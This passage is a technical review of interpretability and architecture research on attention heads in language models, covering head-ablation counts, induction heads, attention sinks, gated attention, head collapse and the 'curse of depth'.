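Venkatesh measured how many heads a model needs for a task, which attention patterns cannot show. He removed heads one after another until performance fell by 80 per cent, in three Pythia models with multi-head attention and three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention. If functions spread across more heads as models grow, larger models should lose more heads before performance falls that far.

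Venkatesh ran the name task, the one about Mary and John, on 500 sentences. The induction task used 200 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained the pair A B once and ended with A, so the model had to predict B. The third task was to complete simple facts, such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh ran it on the facts each model knew and again on the facts every model in its family knew.

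| Model | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts the number of removals better than model size does. He attributes this to the bottleneck that shared keys and values create. Because most large modern models share keys and values, he infers that these models may be easier to interpret than researchers assume.

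However, the removals are not equivalent, because each one in Qwen deletes a key-value head and so disrupts the six or seven query heads that share it. The five query heads that Venkatesh lists as most important for names in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share one key-value head, as do the five listed for each of the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. Each list therefore shows the effect of a single key-value head five times.

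If the induction test also removed whole groups of query heads, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disrupt up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 heads removed from Pythia-6.9B. The number could be lower, because several of the six heads may share a group. A fairer test would remove Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven from the same layer.

Another problem with the single removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is that they take out part of the first layer. In each model, the most important query heads for names and for facts share a first-layer key-value head. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so a component essential to two such different tasks may not be specific to either circuit. Removing it may simply break the model, much as removing four early layers broke Gemma-3-4B in Sok and colleagues' experiment.

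The results for names are compatible with a general breakdown. After the removal, Qwen2.5-7B favoured the right name by only 0.08 logits, as expected if it could no longer process the sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from favouring the right name by 1.37 logits to favouring the wrong one by 1.03. This reversal looks like a more specific effect, but a damaged model might prefer the wrong name just because it occurs twice.

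Venkatesh argues that the damage is specific to the circuit because removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm. That control doesn't account for the first layer's special position. It would be more informative to measure perplexity on ordinary text after the removal, or to remove the same component during the induction test, where the heads with the strongest induction attention are in much later layers. If induction also failed, a general breakdown would be the better explanation.

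Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe as well as in attention design. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen answered questions. With only one family for each design, the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing keys and values from these other differences. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train matched models with and without shared keys and values.

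### What the Pythia models show about size

The Pythia models share a design and training data, so comparing only them avoids most of these problems. Among them, the number of removals has no consistent relationship with size. From 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, it rises slightly for names and induction and nearly doubles for the shared facts, but it falls from 36 to 4 for the facts each model gets right.

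The last two results come from the same model and differ by a factor of 23, so the choice of questions affects the count more than model size does. This is probably because the shared facts are easier. Pythia-6.9B's right answers led by an average of 1.10 logits on those facts, compared with 0.65 on all the facts it answered correctly. A larger lead takes more removals to overturn, even if the same heads produce the answer. The number of removals therefore partly measures how confident the model was at the start.

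The name task has a similar weakness. Pythia-6.9B gave the right name a lead of only 0.55 logits, making that name about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. In Wang and colleagues' study, the much smaller GPT-2 small gave the right name a lead of 3.56 logits, making it about 35 times as likely. Removing two or three heads may be enough to erase the lead in Pythia because it is so small.

Larger models also have more heads in total. The 22 heads removed for induction in Pythia-1.4B are 5.7 per cent of that model's heads, and the 28 removed in Pythia-6.9B are 2.7 per cent. Venkatesh says the larger model's induction circuit is more distributed. It involves more heads, but they are a smaller share of the model's total.

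The result for Pythia-160M casts doubt on the induction test. Removing up to 20 heads did no meaningful damage because the model already couldn't do the task. Its loss was 7.7 nats higher than random guessing, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no working induction heads. Yet one of its heads scored 0.67, apparently the average attention it gave to the correct token.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tracked induction heads as they formed in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They estimated which training samples contributed most to these heads, then retrained the models after removing up to 10 per cent of the samples or adding extra copies of them. The heads formed later or more weakly without the influential samples and sooner with the extra copies. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Changes to the data that strengthened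 the heads also improved in-context learning, and those that weakened the heads worsened it, which suggests that the heads affect what the models predict.

Pythia-160M therefore almost certainly has induction heads, but Venkatesh's test doesn't show their effect. One reason may be that only one token in each sequence recurs. The usual test repeats a whole sequence, which gives the model many cues to copy.

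### How the set of induction heads changes

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports much smaller induction circuits than Venkatesh does. In its five models, the number of induction heads does not rise with the total number of heads or parameters.

| Model | Induction heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3–6 | 144 | 2–4% |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
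| Pythia-1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE (7 billion parameters, 1 billion used per token) | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads, so which model is "larger" depends on whether size is measured in parameters or heads. The circuit counts also depend on the selection rule, as the range for GPT-2 shows. The table covers too few models, all using about a billion parameters or fewer for each token, to establish what happens in much larger ones.

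Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are too close in size for that difference to explain the contrast between three induction heads in the first and 22 removals in the second. A few heads may do most of the copying, while many others contribute a little or take over when those are missing. Alternatively, Venkatesh's procedure may have removed heads that have little effect. The induction scores appear to measure attention, so if the removals followed that ranking, heads that attended to the right token but wrote little would have been removed early. Ranking the heads by how much damage removing each one causes would distinguish these explanations.

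Under either explanation, there is no sign that induction disappears as these models grow. It is still unclear whether larger models have more weak copies and backups around a small core of heads.

### Evidence that each head matters less

The best direct evidence that individual heads matter less in larger models comes from a task about ambiguous words. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, with Pythia-410M, which has 384. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and measured the distance between each model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, here "lamb". These distances explained 15 per cent of the variation in human judgements for Pythia-14M and 52 per cent for Pythia-410M.

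Rivière and Trott looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. In Pythia-14M, most such heads did something narrower. One mainly attended to the previous token, so it missed "friendly" in "friendly sort of lamb". Another still attended to the relevant word when extra words came in between, but generally not when that word was a verb. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the relevant word in all these cases. The heads in the larger model seem to have more general functions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heads lost structure as models grew.

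To test whether the model relies on this attention, Rivière and Trott also set the heads' query and key weights to zero. The heads still produced an output, but their attention no longer depended on the tokens' content. Measured as a percentage of the intact model's score, the score fell by 21 percentage points more than when control heads were ablated the same way in Pythia-14M, and by 0.7 points more in Pythia-410M. In the layer where Pythia-410M's vectors best matched human judgements, the ablation had no measurable effect.

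This roughly thirtyfold difference is consistent with more heads sharing the task, but it probably exaggerates how much the sharing grows. One head is 4 per cent of the smaller model's heads and 0.3 per cent of the larger model's. The larger model also had many more layers that could compensate for the altered heads. In Pythia-14M, the best layer was the one that contained the altered heads, whereas in Pythia-410M the altered heads were in layers 1 to 6 and the best layer was layer 24.

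The comparison also does not clearly test the effect of altering several heads together. Rivière and Trott interpret the Pythia-410M result as the effect of individual heads. Altering 16 of them together would affect the same share of heads as altering one in Pythia-14M. A large drop in performance would support the view that the heads share a function, while no drop would suggest that the task does not need these heads, despite their attention patterns.

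Gupta and colleagues come closer to that test in their study of models that give up correct answers after a misleading hint. In four of five models, replacing the best single head's output with its average had almost no more effect than doing the same to a random head. But patching eight heads together reversed most of the changed answers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

However, the two interventions differ in method as well as in the number of heads. Mean ablation only removes a head's signal, whereas patching replaces it with the signal from the same question without the hint, which may favour the right answer. Mean-ablating all eight heads together would show how much of the contrast comes from redundancy.

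The circuit is also more spread out in the larger of the two patched Qwen models. The table gives the share of changed answers that each patch reversed.

| Model | Eight heads patched | Sixteen heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Sixteen heads in the 14-billion-parameter model had less effect than eight in the smaller one. The selected heads in the larger model still had a clear role, since random sets of heads reversed only a few per cent of answers. Part of the difference between the models may come from how Gupta and colleagues selected the heads. They ranked the larger model's heads on two types of hint and tested them on four, whereas they ranked the smaller model's heads on all four and added a further search on one type.

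Both Qwen models use grouped-query attention, so that design doesn't guarantee a concentrated circuit. Size may explain the difference between them, although two models from one family cannot establish a trend. These ablation studies are somewhat better evidence that heads share functions than that they lose them, but they test heads that the researchers had already linked to a task. A larger model could share its useful functions among more heads and also have more heads with no function.

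### Above 70 billion parameters

There is much less circuit evidence for the largest models. Lieberum and colleagues found that some heads have identifiable functions in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, the sink measurements show where the heads attend on 170 prompts, but not how many heads the model could do without.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with one of the tools Anthropic has built for tracing computation inside models too large to study head by head. The method describes the model's internal state in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how features influence one another on a given prompt. It keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so the trace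 can follow information that passes through a head but cannot explain why the head attended where it did.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to attention scores. The extension works because the query and key behind each score depend linearly on the residual stream if normalisation stays fixed. Suppose the vector at position $i$ is roughly a sum of feature directions $u_a$, each multiplied by its strength $f_a(i)$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then approximately

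$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, (W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K u_b)$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a large term might pair a feature for "an answer is due" at the end of the prompt with a feature for "correct option" at one of the letters. That would show which features made the head attend to that letter, which an attention map alone cannot show.

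For a head with an attention sink, explaining why it gave a word little attention means comparing that word's score with the start marker's. The comparison could reveal features that would raise the word's score enough to overcome the sink, which researchers could then test as triggers. But the comparison leaves out any part of the residual stream that the features don't capture, and researchers still need an intervention to confirm that the head affects the answer.

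Each trace covers a single prompt, so if a head attends to the sink throughout, the trace cannot show whether the head is dormant only on that prompt or has lost its function. Anthropic also does not publish the parameter counts of its Claude models, so even a complete account of their heads would be hard to relate to model size.

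## Whether the pattern can be trained away, and what the model gains

Researchers can also test the two explanations by changing how they build or train a model, then checking whether the pattern still appears and whether the model improves. If heads in deep layers have degenerated, preventing the collapse should free capacity and give a clearly better model of the same size. If heads use sinks to write nothing, those given another way to do so should stop using sinks but still respond to some tokens and ignore others. The loss might then hardly change, because the sinks already let the heads write nothing.

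### Smaller models built from early layers

Sanyal and colleagues based Inheritune on the idea that deep layers waste capacity. They copy the first half of a trained model's layers into a new model, along with its token encodings and output layer, and train the new model for as many steps as the original. If its loss is still higher than the original's, they add the next two layers and train again. GPT-2 Medium took three rounds, ending with 16 layers, while Large and XL took one. The table gives the validation losses.

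| Model | Full depth, 100,000 steps | Reduced depth from scratch, 100,000 steps | Reduced depth from scratch, 200,000 steps | Inheritune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (24 layers, reduced to 16) | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| Large (36 layers, reduced to 18) | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| XL (48 layers, reduced to 24) | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.64 |

In the XL experiment, a 24-layer model trained with Inheritune matched the 48-layer original. A 24-layer model trained from scratch for twice as many steps outperformed both, using about as much compute as the original. The simplest explanation is that 48 layers were too many for so little training. This supports the claim that the original wasted depth, but it doesn't show that attention was the reason.

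The results for the two smaller models support Inheritune more strongly. The layers it copies have already trained for 100,000 steps, so the fair comparison is with the model trained from scratch for 200,000 steps. Inheritune beat that model by 0.02 in Medium and 0.04 in Large. In Medium, the first 12 layers had trained for 400,000 steps by the end, but the extra rounds probably made little difference, since a 16-layer model that took its attention and feed-forward weights directly from the original reached 2.80 after a single round.

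Copying both kinds of weight lowered the loss by twice as much as the two separate reductions added together, so neither kind accounts for this gain alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from the two kinds having been trained together, which healthier attention in the early layers would not easily explain.

Sanyal and colleagues also tried stacking, an older method that doesn't use the deep model. It trains a model with half the intended number of layers, copies those layers to double the depth, and trains again. For XL, stacking reached a loss of 2.65, the same as the 48-layer original. It did worse than Inheritune for Medium (2.84) and Large (2.87).

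The 24-layer XL model trained with Inheritune had less collapsed attention than the original. Only 2 of its last 12 layers were lazy, compared with nearly all of the original's second half. However, the smaller number of layers alone may explain this, since GPT-2 Medium also has 24 layers and had 3 lazy layers in its last 12 when trained from scratch. Measuring the ranks of a 24-layer XL model trained from scratch would show whether inheriting weights also helps reduce the collapse.

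The benchmark results contain one hint that attention improved. Sanyal and colleagues used Inheritune to train two 16-layer models on FineWeb and compared them with their 24- and 32-layer originals on five tests. Both smaller models had an average accuracy 0.3 points higher than their originals. The whole gain came from LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage and usually needs the earlier sentences to do it. LAMBADA scores rose from 20.3 to 23.0 per cent and from 22.2 to 24.1 per cent, while the average of the other four tests fell slightly. Better attention could explain this pattern, but so could chance variation on one test.

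### Other ways for a head to write nothing

Another way to test the no-op account is to remove the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. If all the scores are very low, the weights and the head's output are all close to zero. Models of up to 1 billion parameters trained this way developed no sinks.

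Another option keeps softmax but adds a learned number $b$ to each head:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the output. With $b = 10$ and 100 tokens that all score 0, the tokens together receive 0.45 per cent of the attention. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use this design. DeepSeek-V4 does too, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, its first token can still attract a lot of attention, so a learned sink doesn't always replace the original one.

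Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the current position:

$$g_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i), \qquad \text{output}_i = g_i\, W_O r_i$$

When $g_i$ is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 30 variants of gating. It found no sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with this kind of gate, provided the gate was usually close to zero. The models were also better at predicting text and at handling texts longer than those in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the most effective variant.

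Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to sparsity, meaning that the gate is often nearly closed, and partly to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices combine into a single linear map. A gate between them lets the head compute something that no linear map can. A model could benefit from this even if its sinks had done no harm, so the improvement doesn't show that sinks had been hurting performance.

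Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested which property of the gate removes the sinks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the gate, and measured the share of heads with a sink.

| What the gate depends on | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Residual stream, separate gate for each number in a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5% |
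| Residual stream, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| Residual stream, one gate for all heads together | 10.2 | 31.2% |
| Nothing (a fixed gate per head) | 10.1 | 41.3% |
| Position in the text only | 10.1 | 41.1% |
| Identity of the current token only | 10.0 | 31.1% |

Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own context-dependent gate. This fits the idea that sinks let heads switch off on some inputs.

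About as many heads had sinks with fixed gates as with no gates. If many heads were useless on every text, training could close their gates permanently, and a head with a closed gate gets no signal that would push its attention towards a sink. So either the heads with sinks contribute something on some tokens, or their sinks formed before training could close the gates. Measuring the final values of the fixed gates would help to distinguish these explanations.

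Perplexity fell by at most 0.1, a difference in loss of about 0.01. The gate that depends only on the current token's identity brought the same improvement but left sinks in 31 per cent of heads. At this size, removing sinks and improving predictions are largely separate effects.

### Stronger sinks in better models

Sun and colleagues found several changes that improve a model and strengthen its sinks, whereas improvements should tend to weaken sinks if they were a symptom of wasted capacity. In one comparison, they kept the total width of the heads in each layer at 4,096 and varied how many heads shared it. With 512 heads of width 8, perplexity was 10.7 and 11 per cent of heads had sinks. With 32 heads of width 128, perplexity fell to 10.1 and the share rose to 46 per cent. With 16 heads of width 256, the share rose to 52 per cent but perplexity stayed at 10.1. They suggest that a wide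 head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others, so its queries can pick out the sink reliably.

More training had a similar effect. Doubling the data to 200 billion tokens lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the share of heads with sinks to 63 per cent. But the relationship isn't strict. Keeping the learning rate high until the end of training gave more sinks (57 per cent) but a worse perplexity (10.7). In models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of heads with sinks from 18 to 41 per cent but worsened validation loss from 3.73 to 3.80. Sinks are therefore a poor guide to a model's quality, and having many of them doesn't necessarily mean the model is damaged.

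Sun and colleagues also removed most sinks without changing the architecture. Training normally counts prediction errors at every position. When they counted only errors from position 1,024 onwards, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46 to 13 per cent, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. Other versions that left out early positions cut the share to between 1 and 8 per cent. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, as is often true early in a text.

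This result counts against Barbero and colleagues' theory that sinks protect tokens from too much mixing, because a model trained only on late positions has more tokens to mix and so should need stronger sinks. The result also shows that softmax alone doesn't force a large model to develop sinks in nearly half of its heads. Ran-Milo's proof that sinks are necessary covers only a single head with a specific task, so it doesn't rule this out.

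### Training heads to share the work

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* makes a case closer to the degeneration view, although it accepts that sinks act as gates. If the sink has a value vector of zero, a head's output is

$$r_i = (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}\, v_j$$

The sum is what the head would output if it gave the sink no attention, and the factor $1 - A_{i1}$ scales it down, as an explicit gate would. The paper compares a layer of such heads to a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. MoE routers are known to start sending most tokens to the same few experts, which then get most of the training while the others remain weak. The paper argues that attention heads have the same problem and calls it head collapse.

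The researchers averaged each head's gate over many tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has ordinary attention, a few heads had high averages and many had low ones. The same was true of GPT-OSS-20B, which has learned sinks, and Qwen3-Next, which has explicit gates. Replacing the first-token sink changes how a head switches off, but evidently doesn't make the inactive heads active.

In a 2-billion-parameter model the researchers trained themselves, the same few heads in a layer were the most active on every dataset tested. This is evidence against the idea that most inactive heads would become active on a different kind of text. It doesn't rule out heads that respond only to rare triggers, because an average over many tokens would hide their activity.

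Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss that penalises uneven activity within each layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} H \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the heads' average gates}}{\text{mean of the heads' average gates}}\right)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads in a layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If four heads have average gates of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio in brackets is about 1. If all four averages were 0.25, the ratio would be 0, though the total activity is the same. The penalty therefore targets differences in how often heads are inactive, not inactivity itself.

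The researchers trained models with and without the penalty. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text (lower is better), with average accuracy on ten tests in brackets.

| Parameters | Attention | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 0.8152 (39.5%) | 0.8123 (40.8%) |
| 0.6 billion | Learned sink | 0.8123 (40.3%) | 0.8116 (41.1%) |
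| 0.6 billion | Gated | 0.8176 (40.4%) | 0.8121 (41.4%) |
| 1 billion | Ordinary | 0.7591 (42.6%) | 0.7562 (43.4%) |
| 1 billion | Learned sink | 0.7583 (43.3%) | 0.7567 (43.8%) |
| 1 billion | Gated | 0.7572 (42.7%) | 0.7547 (44.0%) |
| 2 billion | Ordinary | 0.7243 (45.5%) | 0.7198 (46.8%) |
| 2 billion | Learned sink | 0.7226 (46.4%) | 0.7202 (46.5%) |
| 2 billion | Gated | 0.7232 (46.3%) | 0.7197 (47.7%) |

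Learned sinks and gates raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 points over ordinary attention, but the smallest gated model predicted text slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart. The penalty lowered prediction error in all nine comparisons. In the 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention, it lowered the error by 0.0045, about an eighth of the reduction from increasing the model's size from 1 to 2 billion parameters.

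The researchers also fine-tuned existing models with the penalty, exempting the most active heads in each layer to avoid disturbing them. Compared with the same fine-tuning without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 56.5 to 59.0 per cent on six reasoning tests and from 40.5 to 44.0 per cent on six long-document tests. Qwen3-8B's averages rose by 1.7 and 4.7 points, respectively. Individual results varied, and Llama's score on one long-document test fell by 4.5 points.

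This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that preventing collapse improves a model. The modest but consistent gains suggest that ordinary training leaves some heads underused. However, the study did not ablate the heads that became more active. Doing so would show whether the gains depend on those heads or whether the penalty helped in some other way, for example by changing what the most active heads do.

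### The curse of depth

Deep layers may also be weak for a reason largely unrelated to attention. Sanyal and colleagues mainly studied models with pre-layer normalisation (pre-norm), the usual design. Pre-norm normalises the input to each layer but adds the layer's output to a residual stream that keeps growing. Sun and colleagues (2025) argued that this growth makes deep layers ineffective, a problem they called the "curse of depth".

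*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates how the residual stream grows with depth. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. After 64 layers its length is about 8, so the next layer's vector is about an eighth as long as the stream. To have a large effect, a deep layer must write a much longer vector than an early one.

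*Mix-LN* (2024) compared two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation was applied. In the pre-norm model, the deep layers produced very similar representations, and removing almost any single layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, which normalises the stream after each addition, the early layers produced the similar representations. At the start of training, each model's gradients were also smallest in the part of the network where its layers were weak. *Mix-LN* concludes that pre-norm is the root cause of ineffective deep layers. One pair of small models cannot establish this, although the paper reports the same tendency in larger released models.

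Because this explanation covers the feed-forward networks as well as the heads, it could account for Sanyal and colleagues' finding that both kinds of weights matter when a new model inherits layers. An explanation based on attention alone cannot easily account for that finding.

The 2025 group's remedy divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$. It is meant to control the size of each layer's output, but it must also affect attention, because queries and keys are both computed from that input. Each shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{l}$, so their dot product shrinks by a factor of $l$. Suppose the first token scores 8 points more than each of 100 others, which gives it 97 per cent of the attention. With the remedy applied in layer 16 and the same weights, the gap would be half a point and the first token would receive less than 2 per cent. Training can undo this by enlarging the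 query and key weights, and models that normalise queries and keys separately would not be affected. The remedy therefore makes attention more even at first, but it does not treat collapsed heads directly.

It is also unclear whether the remedy makes deep layers more useful. *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models, uses it to give deep layers a proportionate effect on the output. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that changing later layers had less effect on what followed in models with the remedy than in ordinary ones. The random-vector calculation suggests that this is because the remedy shrinks the deep layers' vectors more than it shrinks the stream. If layer $l$ writes a vector of length $1/\sqrt{l}$, the stream is about 2.2 long after 64 layers and the next layer's vector is 0.12 long. That is about 6 per cent of the stream's length,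 compared with about 12 per cent without the remedy.

The same study found that models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more, with or without the remedy. Inheritune's Medium model also gained layers as it trained, so growth may have contributed to its results.

In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with the remedy got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. Extra layers in a pre-norm model can evidently still be useful at more than five times the depth of GPT-2 XL. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a modified post-norm design did better than pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers, so pre-norm may still waste some of its depth.

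Sun, Canziani and colleagues directly tested whether sinks depend on normalisation by trying three alternatives to pre-norm in their 7-billion-parameter models. All three sharply reduced the extreme values usually seen in the residual stream at sink tokens, and perplexity improved by 0.1 to 0.3. But between 42 and 61 per cent of heads still had sinks, compared with 46 per cent under pre-norm. Normalisation therefore doesn't explain why heads attend to the first token, though it may help to explain weak deep layers.

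### Which prediction has fared better

The no-op account has the better record on sinks because it correctly predicted that they would disappear when heads had another way to write nothing. This held in models of different sizes and with three different replacements for the sink. The degeneration account predicted that training the pattern away would improve the model, and it usually does, but only slightly. The clearest improvement came from making heads share the work, which still allows a head to be inactive on any given token. Both accounts can therefore be partly right, since inactivity may be useful to a head even if training divides the work among heads inefficiently.

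The no-op account also predicts that heads stay selective once the sinks are gone, but the evidence for this is thin. None of these language-model studies traced a circuit after the change. They evaluated the new models on prediction error, test scores and attention patterns, which cannot show whether a gated model has the same induction heads or name movers as an ordinary one. The layer interventions in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* come closer to testing function, but they don't isolate heads.

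Fesser and colleagues looked more closely at what replaces the sinks in a vision transformer. Adding gates eliminated the no-op sinks, which had occurred 0.25 times per image, but broadcast sinks, which write a shared vector to many positions, rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. They then added a separate pathway that pools information from the whole image and returns it to every position, along with a penalty to discourage heads from doing the same job. This reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. Image classification accuracy was 60.2 per cent in the original model, 61.0 with gates alone and 60.6 with both changes. The heads had reorganised what they did with hardly any effect on accuracy, and the loss and benchmark results in the language-model studies would not reveal this kind of change.
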